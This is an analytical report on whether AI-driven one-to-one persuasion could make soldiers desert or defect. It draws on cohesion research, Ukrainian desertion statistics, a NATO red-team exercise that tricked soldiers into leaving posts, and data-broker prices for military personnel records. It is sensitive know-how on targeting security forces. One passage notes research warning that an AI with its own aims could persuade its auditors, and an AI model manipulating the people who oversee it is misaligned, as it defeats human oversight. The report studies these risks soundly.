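# Could personalized AI persuasion cause mass defection in armies and other security forces?

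## What mass defection means and what would have to happen

Mass defection occurs when so many members of a force desert, switch sides, surrender or refuse orders that the force can no longer do its job. Armies are the usual example, but it can also happen in police forces, paramilitaries and guard units. "Security forces" here means all the armed bodies whose obedience a government relies on. Most research on such collapses predates large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can hold fluent conversations with very many people at once.

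Suppose a hostile government finds a way to contact the 10,000 soldiers of an enemy division and opens a separate AI conversation with each of them. The AI adapts to each soldier's replies and continues for as long as the soldier keeps answering. Its only goal is to get that soldier to stop fighting. What would have to be true for the division to fall apart?

The scenario describes one-to-one persuasion, in which an AI holds a separate conversation with each target and adapts to what that person writes back. Personalization is narrower and means tailoring a message with data about the recipient, such as a home town or a debt. A chatbot can argue well with a soldier without any such data. The distinction matters because the two may not be equally powerful. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that AI gains political influence mainly by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding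 information, and much less by psychological profiling.

### Five ways to stop fighting

Desertion is leaving one's unit without permission and without joining the enemy. In military law, it usually depends on intent. The United States Code's *Art. 85. Desertion* (2024) defines a deserter as someone who goes absent intending to stay away permanently, or who quits a post to avoid hazardous duty or shirk important service. The maximum penalty in wartime is death. A soldier who leaves for a weekend without permission but intends to return commits the lesser offence of absence without leave.

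Defection is changing sides or openly withdrawing obedience from one's government or organization. Surrender is giving oneself up to the enemy, alone or as a unit, and it has a legal meaning that defection lacks. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, explains that the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. The protection therefore depends on a signal that the other side can see and understand.

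Soldiers can do the last two without leaving. A soldier who refuses orders stays with the unit but openly declines to do something, such as join an attack or fire on a crowd. A soldier who quietly shirks appears to obey but does as little as he or she can get away with. A government can still lose the use of its army when soldiers stay put. In *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, Albrecht and Ohl (2016) classify the choices of soldiers whom a regime orders to put down mass unrest, and they count remaining in the barracks as a form of exit, alongside going into exile.

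Desertion, defection and surrender differ widely in their risks and effects, as an invented example shows. Thirty soldiers hold a bridge. One night four of them walk home, risking prison or worse. The sergeant knows by morning roll call, and the rest of the platoon still holds the bridge, but with longer watches. Next a corporal crosses to the enemy, though either side might shoot him on the way, and tells them where the mines are. He does more damage than the four deserters combined. Finally the lieutenant, cut off and short of ammunition, surrenders himself and the remaining twenty-four soldiers, who have no say in the decision. The enemy has the bridge within the hour.

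If the same platoon had refused an order to attack across the river, the whole battalion would have heard of it that day. The ringleaders would have faced a court-martial, and the platoon would still have held the bridge, because people who will not attack may still defend themselves. If the soldiers had instead shirked, by firing high and reporting patrols they never made, they would have run little risk. But hardly anyone could have seen it, including the enemy who wanted them to shirk, and it would have had no visible effect until an assault came.

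*I'm dusting (2015)*, a blog post on the American Civil War by a scholar of desertion in the Spanish Civil War, notes that surrender, capture, temporary absence and desertion are hard to tell apart in records, and suggests that there may have been incentives to under-report. Even a very large number of absences is not necessarily mass defection in the sense used here. According to Press24's *Во Украина има 200.000 принудно отсутни војници* (2026), a report from a North Macedonian outlet, Mykhailo Fedorov said in August 2026 that Ukraine's army listed more than 200,000 of its members as absent without leave. Fedorov, who had been defence minister until shortly before then, called this one of the most serious challenges. But Ukraine's forces went on fighting, and in November they were running radio stations aimed at getting Russian soldiers to give up, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian psyop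 radio mixes Russian rock with instructions on how to surrender* (2026).

### Five steps from a message to a collapse

Researchers who study political campaigns divide persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to AI. To break up an armed force, a campaign would also have to get the force's members to act on the message, coordinate their actions with one another, and offer them a way out that they can use.

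**Reaching the person.** Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users shown the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is under 1%. At that rate, the division of 10,000 would yield about 88 conversations. The rate may differ between soldiers and American social media users, since a bored sentry may be more willing to chat or may have no phone. Whatever the rate is, it limits how many soldiers can reach the later steps.

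**Soldiers would have to believe the message.** A stranger who urges a soldier to quit is probably the enemy, or else the soldier's own security service setting a trap, so the soldier may reject even a true and well-argued message.

**Changing an action.** A soldier can come to think the war is wrong and still report for duty. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation, in petition-signing experiments, between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. Behaviour changed mostly among people who already supported the cause. If the same holds in an army, the campaign would work mainly on soldiers who already want to leave. If one in five of the 88 left, the division would lose about eighteen people, which would hardly affect it unless others followed.

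**Coordinating.** Whether others follow depends on what soldiers expect of each other. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, treat surrender, desertion and defection as a single choice to "abandon" and describe what a soldier stands to gain or lose. Fighting has a personal cost, *c*. It brings a benefit, *b*, only if enough comrades fight too. Abandoning brings no benefit and has its own cost, *k*, such as punishment by commanders or harsh treatment in captivity. If *p* is the chance, in the soldier's eyes, that enough comrades will fight, then fighting is worth *pb* − *c* and leaving is worth −*k*. The soldier stays as long as

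*p* > (*c* − *k*) / *b*

With *c* = 5, *k* = 2 and *b* = 6, the soldier fights if *p* seems greater than one half. An argument that the cause is worthless lowers *b*, and a believable promise of good treatment lowers *k*. News that the next company has left lowers *p*, so departures can cascade, each making the next more likely. If punishment is so harsh that *k* exceeds *c*, the soldier stays however low *p* is. Ten thousand private conversations do not lower *p* by themselves, because each soldier knows only what was said in their own.

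**Getting out.** A soldier who has decided to leave still has to cross a minefield, get past the military police, or find enemy troops who will hold their fire. A promise of safety helps only if the soldier has good reason to expect the other side to keep it.

Failure at any of these points can stop the campaign. Soldiers may fully believe the message but have nowhere to go, or they may have a clear route home but stay because nobody else is leaving. The steps need not come in this order, and they affect each other. When a comrade reaches safety and phones back, the offer becomes more believable, the route more familiar and the next departure more likely.

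### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The clearest change is that persuasion has become cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs per conversation, so 10,000 conversations would cost about $500. A human team would need thousands of hours and speakers of the right language and dialect, and its members would tire. An AI system can switch languages, resume a conversation after three weeks of silence and answer the question that worries a particular soldier. Meduza reports that Ukraine's surrender broadcasts differ from one sector of the front to the next, but a radio listener cannot ask what will happen to his mother if his commander reports him as a deserter.

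In that same advertising trial, however, computing was a small part of the cost. When Chen and colleagues offered users no payment, each conversation cost $3.68, nearly all of it spent on finding someone willing to talk. Cheap text does not obviously make it easier for soldiers to reach the enemy's lines or reduce their punishment if they are caught. Nor does it give them a reason to trust the side that was shelling them yesterday, and they might trust it less if they learn that the sympathetic messages came from a machine working through a list.

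### Three kinds of target

The discussion so far has been about rank-and-file soldiers. There are many of them and each can be replaced, so a campaign aimed at them has to persuade a large number, and the hardest step is getting them to act together.

A single decision by a commander can remove a whole unit. Lynn, in *Leaving the Fight*, a history of surrender in Western warfare, offers no precise figures but judges that most prisoners of war did not choose captivity but were surrendered by their own state or military leaders. A commander can also take a unit over to the other side. When General Ali Mohsen joined the opposition during Yemen's uprising in 2011, members of his division went with him, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The Center contrasts Yemen with a small country where officers could closely watch and punish their subordinates, who had little room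 to act on their own preferences. Albrecht, writing on the Arab Spring, treats officer defections and mass desertions as separate forms of insubordination. An attacker who targets a commander has to persuade one person instead of thousands, but that person has more to lose and is probably harder to fool.

Small technical staffs differ from both. The people who run a critical AI system may number a few dozen, so "mass" defection could mean the loss of ten of them. They are insiders, people with authorized access to an organization's systems, sites or secrets, and one who stays and misuses that access could do more harm than several who resign. They can also leave much more easily than soldiers, since in most countries a civilian engineer can give notice. Another possibility has no military parallel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,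 2026) warns that an AI system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people whose job is to audit it.

### The case for worry and the case for doubt

Those who worry can point to AI's ability to persuade and to interest in using it among armed forces and their supporters. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems changed people's political views more than champion debaters did, and they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the United States wanted machine-learning technology for propaganda campaigns overseas. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, describes Russian sources that use AI-generated videos to claim ground Russia has not taken. A soldier who believes such a video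 has one more reason to think the fight is lost. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute focused on transatlantic security, the retired US colonel Brian Michelson expects pressure as well as argument, with automated attacks on the bank accounts, friendships and reputations of service members and their families at almost no cost per victim. The persuasion doesn't have to last, because a soldier needs to leave only once, and Ukraine's absentee figures suggest that a long war can bring a great many people close to leaving.

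Doubters point out that the participants in those experiments had little at stake. They were paid volunteers in a safe place, and the most they could lose to the charity appeal was a £1 bonus. The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned again, typically ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. A soldier may have to wait that long for a chance to get away. The same researchers list obstacles outside the laboratory, including login and identity checks that keep an AI system from its targets, and the difficulty of getting anyone to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation without pay. Armies can also confiscate phones, punish soldiers who reply and keep them among comrades who expect them to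 stay. Lehmann and Zhukov, who studied conventional battles from 1939 to 2011, found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender when others had recently done so, and they argue that mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent. On that view, the first departures are the hardest to obtain, and a campaign of private messages would have to produce them before it could benefit from soldiers following one another.

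## What keeps soldiers in their units and what makes them leave

Soldiers have reasons to stay and to leave long before an enemy contacts them. Researchers disagree about which reasons matter most, and the answer affects how much an outsider could achieve. A political argument might sway a soldier who fights for a cause, but it will probably have little effect on one who fights for his friends.

### Comrades, belief and fear in the German army

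The classic explanation comes from Shils and Janowitz (1948), *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, a study of why the German armed forces kept fighting long after defeat had become likely. It attributes their persistence to the soldier's "primary group", the comrades in his company with whom he lived and fought. He fought on while this group gave him companionship and respect, and Nazi convictions added very little. When the group broke up, for example because its leaders had died or food and medical care had stopped coming, he thought mainly of his own survival and rarely made a last stand.

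The German army worked to build close-knit groups of soldiers. *Hitler's Army* (Bartov, 1991) describes how it drew each unit's recruits from one region, trained them together and sent the wounded back to their old comrades after they recovered. Junior commanders called their men *Kinder* (children).

Shils and Janowitz also found that Allied messages about the wickedness of the Nazi system mostly failed while soldiers' groups held together. Messages about staying alive worked better, especially on soldiers whose groups had already broken up. On this account, outsiders cannot persuade a soldier to leave a working unit, but once battle has broken the unit, their messages help bring in the survivors. An AI might conceivably do a little more than a leaflet, because chatting with a lonely soldier every night could replace some of the company he has lost, but nobody has shown this in an army.

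Bartov's first objection is that Shils and Janowitz relied on interviews and questionnaires from prisoners whom the Western Allies had captured late in the war or just after it. These prisoners had good reason to play down their Nazism to captors who considered it criminal. They may also have been more demoralized than soldiers who were still fighting. And most of the German army fought in the east, against the Soviet Union.

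His second objection, about timing, is harder to answer. By November 1941, five months into the invasion of the Soviet Union, most German infantry divisions there had lost half their men. The army hurried replacements to the front in mixed battalions, with little regard for where the men came from. If the primary group held the army together, resistance should have crumbled that winter. Instead, the army fought with more determination than before and kept fighting for more than three years.

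Bartov explains this by ideology and harsh discipline. The Wehrmacht executed about 15,000 of its own men, but it let troops plunder and shoot civilians without punishment, which gave them an outlet for their anger. The army also taught them that the Soviets would kill any German who surrendered and that a Soviet victory would end civilization. Bartov's best evidence is that German soldiers fought to the end in the east, where the old groups had largely gone, but put up little last-ditch resistance in the west, where losses were lower and more of the groups survived. During the last months of the war, tens of thousands tried to get away from the eastern front to surrender in the west.

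Lehmann and Zhukov's rule, *p* > (*c* − *k*) / *b*, helps explain the difference between the fronts. In the earlier example, the soldier stayed if *p* seemed greater than one half. If he expects his captors to shoot him, the cost of leaving, *k*, may rise from 2 to 5, which equals the cost of fighting, *c*. The threshold then falls to zero, and he fights on even if he has almost no faith in the soldiers beside him.

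The comparison does not show that ideology was the main reason soldiers kept fighting, because a soldier could dread Soviet captivity without believing in Hitler. Bartov himself writes that German soldiers were right to think they had a better chance of surviving capture in the west. Shils and Janowitz conceded that fear of the Russians probably strengthened resistance, and they traced some of that fear to guilt about what Germans had done in Russia. An earlier article by Peter Weidenreich, also based on interrogations of German prisoners, credited comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler, according to a passage by the historian Stephen Fritz in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016). That combination fits the evidence better than any single factor. Fear of the enemy is the most promising factor for a persuader to target, because it depends on how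 soldiers expect captors to behave, and new information can change that expectation.

### Liking one another and wanting to do the job

Part of the argument about small groups is about what "cohesion" means. Social cohesion is how much the members of a unit like one another, and task cohesion is their shared commitment to the job. A gun crew whose members can't stand each other may still fire on time, and a group of close friends may agree that the war is no longer worth fighting.

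Researchers who stress social cohesion, following Shils and Janowitz, hold that soldiers fight so as not to let their friends down. Critics reply that friendship can also lead soldiers to leave, and that what matters is whether the friends want to fight. Ruslan, a Ukrainian soldier whose story appears in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's AWOL and military desertion crisis*, went with a company of about 70 into a village they had been told was empty, and 16 came back. He then walked for two days to the city of Kharkiv with four others, hiding in an empty house and moving only at night. Having others with him did not keep him at the front, and it may well have made the walk easier.

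Soldiers can also stay committed to the job after losing their commitment to their unit. Slidstvo.Info's *I joined the army voluntarily, but I can’t leave the army voluntarily* describes a three-person Ukrainian crew that shoots down Russian drones. All three had left earlier units without permission, and they told reporters they had moved because their new unit offered better supplies and treatment.

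It is hard to measure whether friendship or commitment to a shared task matters more to cohesion. Units that do well tend to become friendlier, so friendship may be as much a result of success as a cause of it. But the answer affects what an AI could achieve in private conversations with soldiers. If friendship matters more, the AI is competing with a soldier's friends and will usually lose. If the shared task matters more, a whole group of friends could give up on it together, but the AI would have to persuade several of them at about the same time, or one whom the others follow.

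### Who serves beside whom

Costa and Kahn tested this on a much larger scale in *Heroes and Cowards*, using the life histories of more than 40,000 American Civil War soldiers. The Union Army raised many of its companies locally, so some consisted largely of men with the same origins and trade, while others were mixed. This lets researchers compare desertion between the two kinds of company. Soldiers were more likely to stay when the men around them resembled them in ethnicity, age and occupation.

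This evidence avoids one weakness of the Wehrmacht study because it rests largely on what soldiers did, and much less on what prisoners told their captors. But nobody assigned men to companies at random, and neighbours who enlisted together may have differed from other recruits in ways that no record shows. They would also have to live with one another afterwards. A man who deserted from a company of strangers could hope to start again at home, whereas a man who deserted from a company of neighbours would return to people who knew what he had done. Costa and Kahn also studied how communities dealt with men who had betrayed their comrades, and what happened to those men after the war.

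Affection and fear of disgrace both give a soldier more to lose by leaving. If they raise *k* from 2 to 3 in the earlier example, he stays as long as he thinks the chance that enough others will fight is above one third. A persuader cannot change who serves in a company. He might have more success with mixed companies, where soldiers have less to lose by leaving, but that would be true whether he used an AI or a leaflet, and those soldiers would be more likely to leave even if nobody tried to persuade them.

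### Trust and punishment in the Spanish Civil War

Similar backgrounds may matter because they help soldiers predict what their comrades will do. In a 2020 book on desertion in civil wars, summarized in *Desertion*, a review by Worsnop (2021), the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin argues that fighters stay when they trust that those around them want to fight too. They judge this by acts that an uncommitted person would be unlikely to perform, such as volunteering, accepting hard training, or belonging to a political movement before the war, when there was less to gain from it.

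McLauchlin tested this on the Republican side of the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, using detailed records of soldiers and officers. In 1937 the Republic moved from volunteer militias to conscription, which left some battalions with mostly volunteers and others with mostly conscripts. Volunteers who served among conscripts were more likely to desert than conscripts who served among volunteers. If desertion depended only on a soldier's own commitment, the volunteers should have deserted less. The result makes sense if *p* matters, since a committed soldier who expects the rest of his unit to run has little reason to stay.

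In McLauchlin's work, friendship alone had no reliable effect on desertion. Without signs of commitment, social ties could even help soldiers who wanted to desert find each other and leave together. These findings support critics of the idea that social cohesion keeps soldiers in their units.

He also finds that punishing soldiers for actual attempts to desert can deter others, but that threatening soldiers for what they are, such as members of a class or ethnic group with a reputation for disloyalty, can drive even committed ones to leave. The same rule as before explains why. If a harsher penalty for deserters raises *k* from 2 to 4, the threshold falls from one half to one sixth, and more soldiers stay. If officers also punish suspects who have done nothing, staying becomes worse and *c* rises from 5 to 7. The threshold then returns to one half, which cancels the deterrent effect. The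 suspect may well be worse off than before, because comrades who distrust him are less likely to stand by him, which lowers *p*.

Worsnop doubts that the evidence isolates the effect of trust. Many of the committed soldiers chose their own units, and the Republic gave fighters the option to leave when it turned its militias into a regular army, so those who stayed may have held together simply because they were more motivated. Worsnop also notes that the Islamic State and the Viet Cong turned many uncommitted recruits into effective fighters, so soldiers need not be committed when they join. The comparison of volunteers and conscripts partly addresses the concern about who chose to join and stay, though volunteers who ended up among conscripts may have differed from other volunteers.

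If trust holds units together, an outsider has more opportunity to interfere than under any other explanation, because trust is a belief that a stranger can try to damage. The attempt would often fail, because soldiers who have spent months under fire together know far more about each other than an outsider using AI does. Soldiers in new units know less about each other and are probably easier to unsettle. A commander who learns that the enemy is using AI to message his troops may also begin to suspect everyone with a phone, and if he punishes people on suspicion, he could cause desertions that the messages did not.

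### Why soldiers leave in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence on desertion, although nobody knows exactly how many soldiers have left. Ukrainian law counts an absence as a crime after three days and, like American law, separates it from desertion by intent. According to *Inside Ukraine's Desertion Crisis* (Frontelligence Insight, 2025), investigators opened 59,606 cases of absence and 29,521 of desertion between January 2022 and September 2024. By September 2025 the totals had reached 235,646 and 53,954, a combined increase of about 200,000 cases in a year.

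A month later the totals were about 255,000 and 56,200, according to IntelliNews' *Russia has a desertion problem. Ukraine has a manpower crisis*. The increase since September is about 21,600, which agrees with the record 21,602 cases The Kyiv Independent reports for October 2025. The Prosecutor General's Office stopped publishing the data in November 2025, and the public has since had to rely on statements by officials. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister on 14 January 2026, he told parliament that 200,000 soldiers were absent and another 2 million people were wanted for evading mobilization, according to The Kyiv Independent's *2 million Ukrainians evading mobilization, another 200,000 soldiers AWOL* (2026). In August he again gave a figure of more than 200,000. Either the number had stopped rising quickly or he was repeating a round figure.

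The number of cases can exceed the number of soldiers who are absent, because the same soldier may leave twice and a case stays open after he returns until a court deals with it. Frontelligence Insight estimated in November 2025 that the cases represented roughly 150,000 people. This is lower than the figure the minister gave two months later, and neither is based on a published count.

The Kyiv Independent interviewed deserters, commanders, officials and officers who provide psychological support. The most common reasons they gave for desertion were conflicts with commanders, exhaustion, breakdowns caused by fear of death, and shortages of soldiers and equipment. Illia, a tank commander, deserted after seven missions that he did not expect to survive. On the last one, an air strike disabled his tank and the promised evacuation never came, so the crew walked out through a minefield. His ten-year-old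 daughter had begged him not to die. A drone operator told Slidstvo.Info that after he and his crew spent two days escaping from a burning position, their commanders first asked about the satellite terminal and the generator.

Soldiers at the front become exhausted because too few others are available to relieve them. Ukraine's Office of the Military Ombudsman surveyed 1,616 service members who had spent long periods in forward positions, along with 174 commanders. Among soldiers who had gone there without proper training, one in three failed to recover afterwards (Мирний, 2026, *One in three soldiers without proper training fails to recover*). Mobilized soldiers also have no set date for leaving the army. The ombudsman has proposed that a year on combat orders should count towards grounds for leaving (Vivdych, 2026, *One year on combat orders could give Ukraine's mobilized soldiers grounds*),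 but the decision rests with the General Staff, the defence ministry and parliament.

Family problems also push soldiers to leave. Among soldiers with more than 18 months at the front, Frontelligence Insight lists childcare, trouble with spouses and the care of elderly parents as common reasons for leaving, together with refused requests for a transfer. Because of these refusals, the totals for unauthorized absence include many soldiers who left to join another Ukrainian unit. In the drone company that Slidstvo.Info visited, half the soldiers had an unauthorized absence on their records. One had told his commanders that he was leaving and shaken hands with them. The army has since made such moves harder, and nobody has published how many absences were moves of this kind.

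Many soldiers who leave later return. More than 29,000 did so under an amnesty between November 2024 and August 2025. In October 2026 the defence ministry said that a large share of those returning under a newer procedure had gone back to combat posts, as Карп’як reports in *У Міноборони повідомили, скільки військових повернулися до підрозділів за спрощеною програмою*.

Whether soldiers desert depends on opportunity as well as motive. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Ukrainian soldiers use training in Germany to desert* that more than 80 Ukrainian soldiers deserted while training in a single German state. Inside Ukraine, absence can bring five to ten years in prison, but the police located only 12,500 of the soldiers in the 33,800 absence reports they received over eighteen months. The police figures come from Lenta.ru's *Нацполиция Украины раскрыла данные о числе найденых дезертиров ВСУ* (2026),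 a Russian report on Ukrainian data, and call for some caution. Three deserters told The Kyiv Independent that they had found construction jobs and still went out to restaurants on their days off.

None of the soldiers whose stories these two Ukrainian outlets told mentioned an enemy message as a reason for leaving. They were few, and anyone swayed by Russian propaganda would hardly want to tell a Ukrainian reporter, but what they described was enough to explain why they left. In the previous section's imaginary campaign, a division of 10,000 lost about eighteen soldiers. By comparison, the commander of a single Ukrainian brigade, the 53rd, says it was recording up to 380 absences a month when he took over in spring 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). With so many soldiers already leaving, an attacker might not be able to tell whether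 the campaign had worked. The commander says the brigade has since become better at keeping its soldiers, and he credits its new leadership. He has an interest in saying so, though his account agrees with what the deserters say about why they left.

Pay seems to do more to replace deserters than to prevent desertion. Mariana Katzarova, a United Nations special rapporteur, has estimated that more than 50,000 Russian soldiers have deserted since 2022, nearly a tenth of the Russian force in Ukraine. *Punishments for desertion*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites her estimate along with reports that Russian courts convicted more than 13,500 soldiers of related offences in 2024. Russia has largely made up the losses with well-paid volunteers, according to IntelliNews. Ukrainian soldiers lose their pay and benefits if they desert, but a great many have deserted anyway.

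A persuader therefore has many unhappy soldiers to talk to. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that AI conversations changed behaviour mostly among people who already agreed, and in an exhausted brigade many people already want to leave. But they usually want to go home, rest or serve under a better officer. Ruslan, for example, called himself a patriot when he explained why he had walked away. An enemy who asks such a soldier to fight for the other side has misunderstood what he wants, whereas one who encourages him to go home is encouraging something he may do anyway.

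### What a conversation could alter

The table sorts the causes into beliefs that an outsider could change through conversation, existing hardships that an outsider could exploit by drawing attention to them at the right moment, and causes that conversation could not affect. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in this section, since nobody has measured these effects in an army at war.

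| Cause | What a conversation could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of what captors will do | Alter | It is a prediction, and a believable promise can change it |
| Trust that comrades will fight | Alter, mainly in new units | Soldiers who know each other well have better evidence than a stranger can offer |
| Belief in the cause | Alter, but perhaps with little effect on conduct | Soldiers who doubt the cause may stay for other reasons |
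| Expected punishment for leaving | Alter the expectation only | The penalty itself depends on police, courts and commanders |
| Friendship within the unit | Exploit once losses have broken up the group | An intact group competes with the persuader |
| Anger at a commander | Exploit | The anger comes from orders and losses, and may lead only to a transfer |
| Exhaustion | Exploit | Only rest and replacements relieve it |
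| Family need | Exploit | The need is real, and usually draws the soldier home, not to the enemy |
| Pay | Exploit complaints about it | Changing what a soldier earns takes money |
| Make-up of the company | Not touch | Recruiters and commanders decide who serves together |
| Casualties, supplies and length of deployment | Not touch | These depend on the fighting and on how many soldiers are available |
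| A physical chance to leave | Not touch | It depends on where the soldier is and who is guarding the way |

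## Finding soldiers and reaching them one by one

To influence an exhausted or frightened soldier, a persuader has to be able to contact him. That requires knowing who serves in the force and having a phone number, account or other channel for each person. The message then has to arrive, and the soldier has to decide that the sender is worth answering. Research suggests that finding soldiers is cheap, at least in rich countries in peacetime. There is less evidence on whether they answer, and the best of it comes from studies in which researchers lied about who they were.

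### An experiment on soldiers in Latvia

The best-known test took place during a military exercise in Latvia in the summer of 2018, according to VOA, a US government broadcaster. Researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which studies influence campaigns, joined the exercise's "red team", the group that plays the enemy. The team wanted to see how much it could learn about the participants and whether it could use this to make them leave their positions or neglect their duties, according to *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019). It spent three to four weeks preparing.

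The researchers created Facebook pages and closed groups that seemed to belong to the exercise. They also created five fake profiles, four of which impersonated real members of the armed forces. *Attacking Soldiers on Social Media* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a fuller account from *Wired*. The researchers advertised the pages to soldiers, then used the fake profiles to ask those who joined the groups about their battalions and their work.

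The researchers identified every member of certain units and found the exact locations of several battalions. Every soldier they tricked through direct contact gave them phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment. *Wired* reported that they identified 150 soldiers and got some to leave their positions against orders. Janis Sarts, the centre's director, told the magazine that "everybody has a button", which might be money, an appealing date or a family matter, and that public information is enough to find it.

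The whole operation cost $60, according to *NATO Troops Were Located, Tricked Into Disobeying Orders in Research Experiment* (2019). That is 40 cents for each of the 150 soldiers, though the total almost certainly excludes several weeks of the researchers' time. Bay and Biteniece give neither figure. According to The Economist's *Preparing for conflicts by cyber-means* (2019), the exercise mobilized more than 10,000 people and the researchers could identify about 10% of them, which would be roughly 1,000. The Economist also mentions only one soldier leaving his post. The larger count may cover everyone whose name the team could find, and the smaller only those it dealt with, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

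Bay and Biteniece also withhold their exact methods and success rate for security reasons, so nobody outside the team knows how many soldiers it approached for each one who walked off. The stakes were also low, because a soldier who slips away from an exercise to meet someone expects to be back by morning and does not think he is helping an enemy. The experiment therefore shows that a stranger can change what some soldiers do, which is more than most studies of propaganda show, but not that a stranger can make them desert.

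Facebook took only one or two hours to suspend the team's pages that imitated an official army page. Other bait pages lasted two weeks, and when Facebook closed them, the researchers lost the audience they had paid to gather. Three of the four profiles that impersonated real people were gone within a day, while the invented profile and the closed groups survived. The armed forces reported several of the fakes and once circulated a warning about a page.

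According to a later NATO StratCom COE guide for armed forces, an adversary doesn't need large resources or advanced technical skills to be a threat online. That is a fair conclusion about spying on soldiers. The main resource needed to persuade them in 2018 was people who could keep up several false identities at once, and today's AI could do most of that work. It could also replace suspended profiles quickly, but each new profile would start with no friends and no history.

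### What data brokers sell

Companies already sell lists of soldiers, so an attacker may not need to trick soldiers into revealing themselves. Data brokers collect personal information from public records, apps and other companies and sell it, mostly to advertisers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) spent a year at Duke University finding out what a stranger could buy. They searched the websites of 533 brokers for military terms, contacted twelve brokers and bought data from three. For some purchases, they used a .asia web domain and an internet address in Singapore to see whether brokers treated a foreign buyer differently.

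They made eight purchases for roughly $10,000 in total, covering about 45,000 current or former service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives. The table shows six of the purchases.

| People on the list | Records | Price per record | Some of the details included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty personnel | 5,000 | $0.125 | Home and email addresses, mobile number |
| Friends and family of personnel | 5,000 | $0.20 | Home and email addresses |
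| Military personnel, with health data | 15,000 | about $0.22 | Contact details, 15 ailments and health conditions |
| Active-duty personnel in Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia | 4,951 | $0.213 | Politics, religion, income, credit rating, children at home |
| Active-duty personnel and veterans (.asia buyer) | 5,000 | $0.12 | Mobile number, marital status, interest in gambling |
| Active-duty personnel and veterans around three bases and Washington, DC (.asia buyer) | 5,048 | $0.25 | Religion, credit rating, ages and sexes of children |

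At these prices, contact details for a division of 10,000 would cost between $1,200 and $3,200. Larger orders cost less per record. According to Axios' *Study* (2023), at least one broker offered records on more than 1.5 million service members for as little as a cent each.

Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a verified company, and one that dealt in location data would not sell it for military sites. Another said it would have to check the buyers' identity, but dropped the requirement when they changed their payment method. Sherman and colleagues saw no sign that the three brokers they bought from placed extra limits on the .asia buyer, except that one hinted it would not sell financial data to unverified customers.

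Since then the United States has restricted sales to its rivals. A 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, forbids brokers to sell sensitive data, including whether someone is in the armed forces, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. In January 2025 the Justice Department added a rule against large transfers of personal data to countries it considers a security concern. But Defense Department officials quoted in *Information Environment* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, said the rule would not restrict sales inside the United States or to foreign buyers with no link to those countries. A front company in a friendly country might still get the data. GAO investigators also found brokers offering what they claimed were service members' names, private email addresses and phone numbers. Some of these offers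 were on the dark web, where sellers are unlikely to follow the rule.

These lists matter most if personalizing a message makes it more persuasive. An attacker could use a credit rating or a child's age to choose which worry to raise first, and a mobile number to contact the soldier. The Duke study covers American brokers and American personnel, so it doesn't show whether anyone could buy a similar list of Russian or Chinese conscripts. The lists also don't show who is about to desert. Ukrainian deserters gave reasons such as a commander who refused a transfer or an evacuation that never came. These were recent events inside their units, and a marketing company would not know about them. The AI could learn of such events without bought data if a soldier mentioned them in conversation.

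### Texts, threats and a false surrender

Attackers in wartime have sometimes texted soldiers without knowing their names or numbers. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that Ukrainian soldiers fighting Russian-backed forces in the east were getting threatening texts. One warned that someone would find their bodies when the snow melted, and every phone in the group received it at the same moment. The agency concluded that the senders almost certainly used equipment that imitates a mobile phone mast, which reaches whoever is nearby.

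Families received messages too. Liam Collins, a US Army colonel, described one Russian tactic in 2018. Soldiers got texts saying they were surrounded and abandoned, and minutes later their families got texts saying the soldiers had been killed. The relatives called or texted to check, and artillery then struck the place where many phones were active. Neither account includes a count of soldiers who left because of a text. If Collins is right, though, Ukrainian soldiers learned that using a phone after such a message could be fatal, which would make it harder for anyone to start a sincere conversation with them later.

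American troops had a similar experience in April 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. WhatsApp messages warned troops in the Persian Gulf that drones and missiles would soon target them (Rempfer, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers sent menacing texts to US service members*). The senders signed as Handala, a hacking group with suspected ties to Iranian intelligence. They also suggested that Marines call home to say goodbye, according to Cluley (2026, *Iran-linked Handala hackers leak US Marines data, send chilling WhatsApp threats*). Handala claimed to hold personal information on thousands of troops, but some of the phone numbers it leaked were incomplete or out of date. Navy investigators confirmed that Marines and sailors had received a threat but would not say how many.

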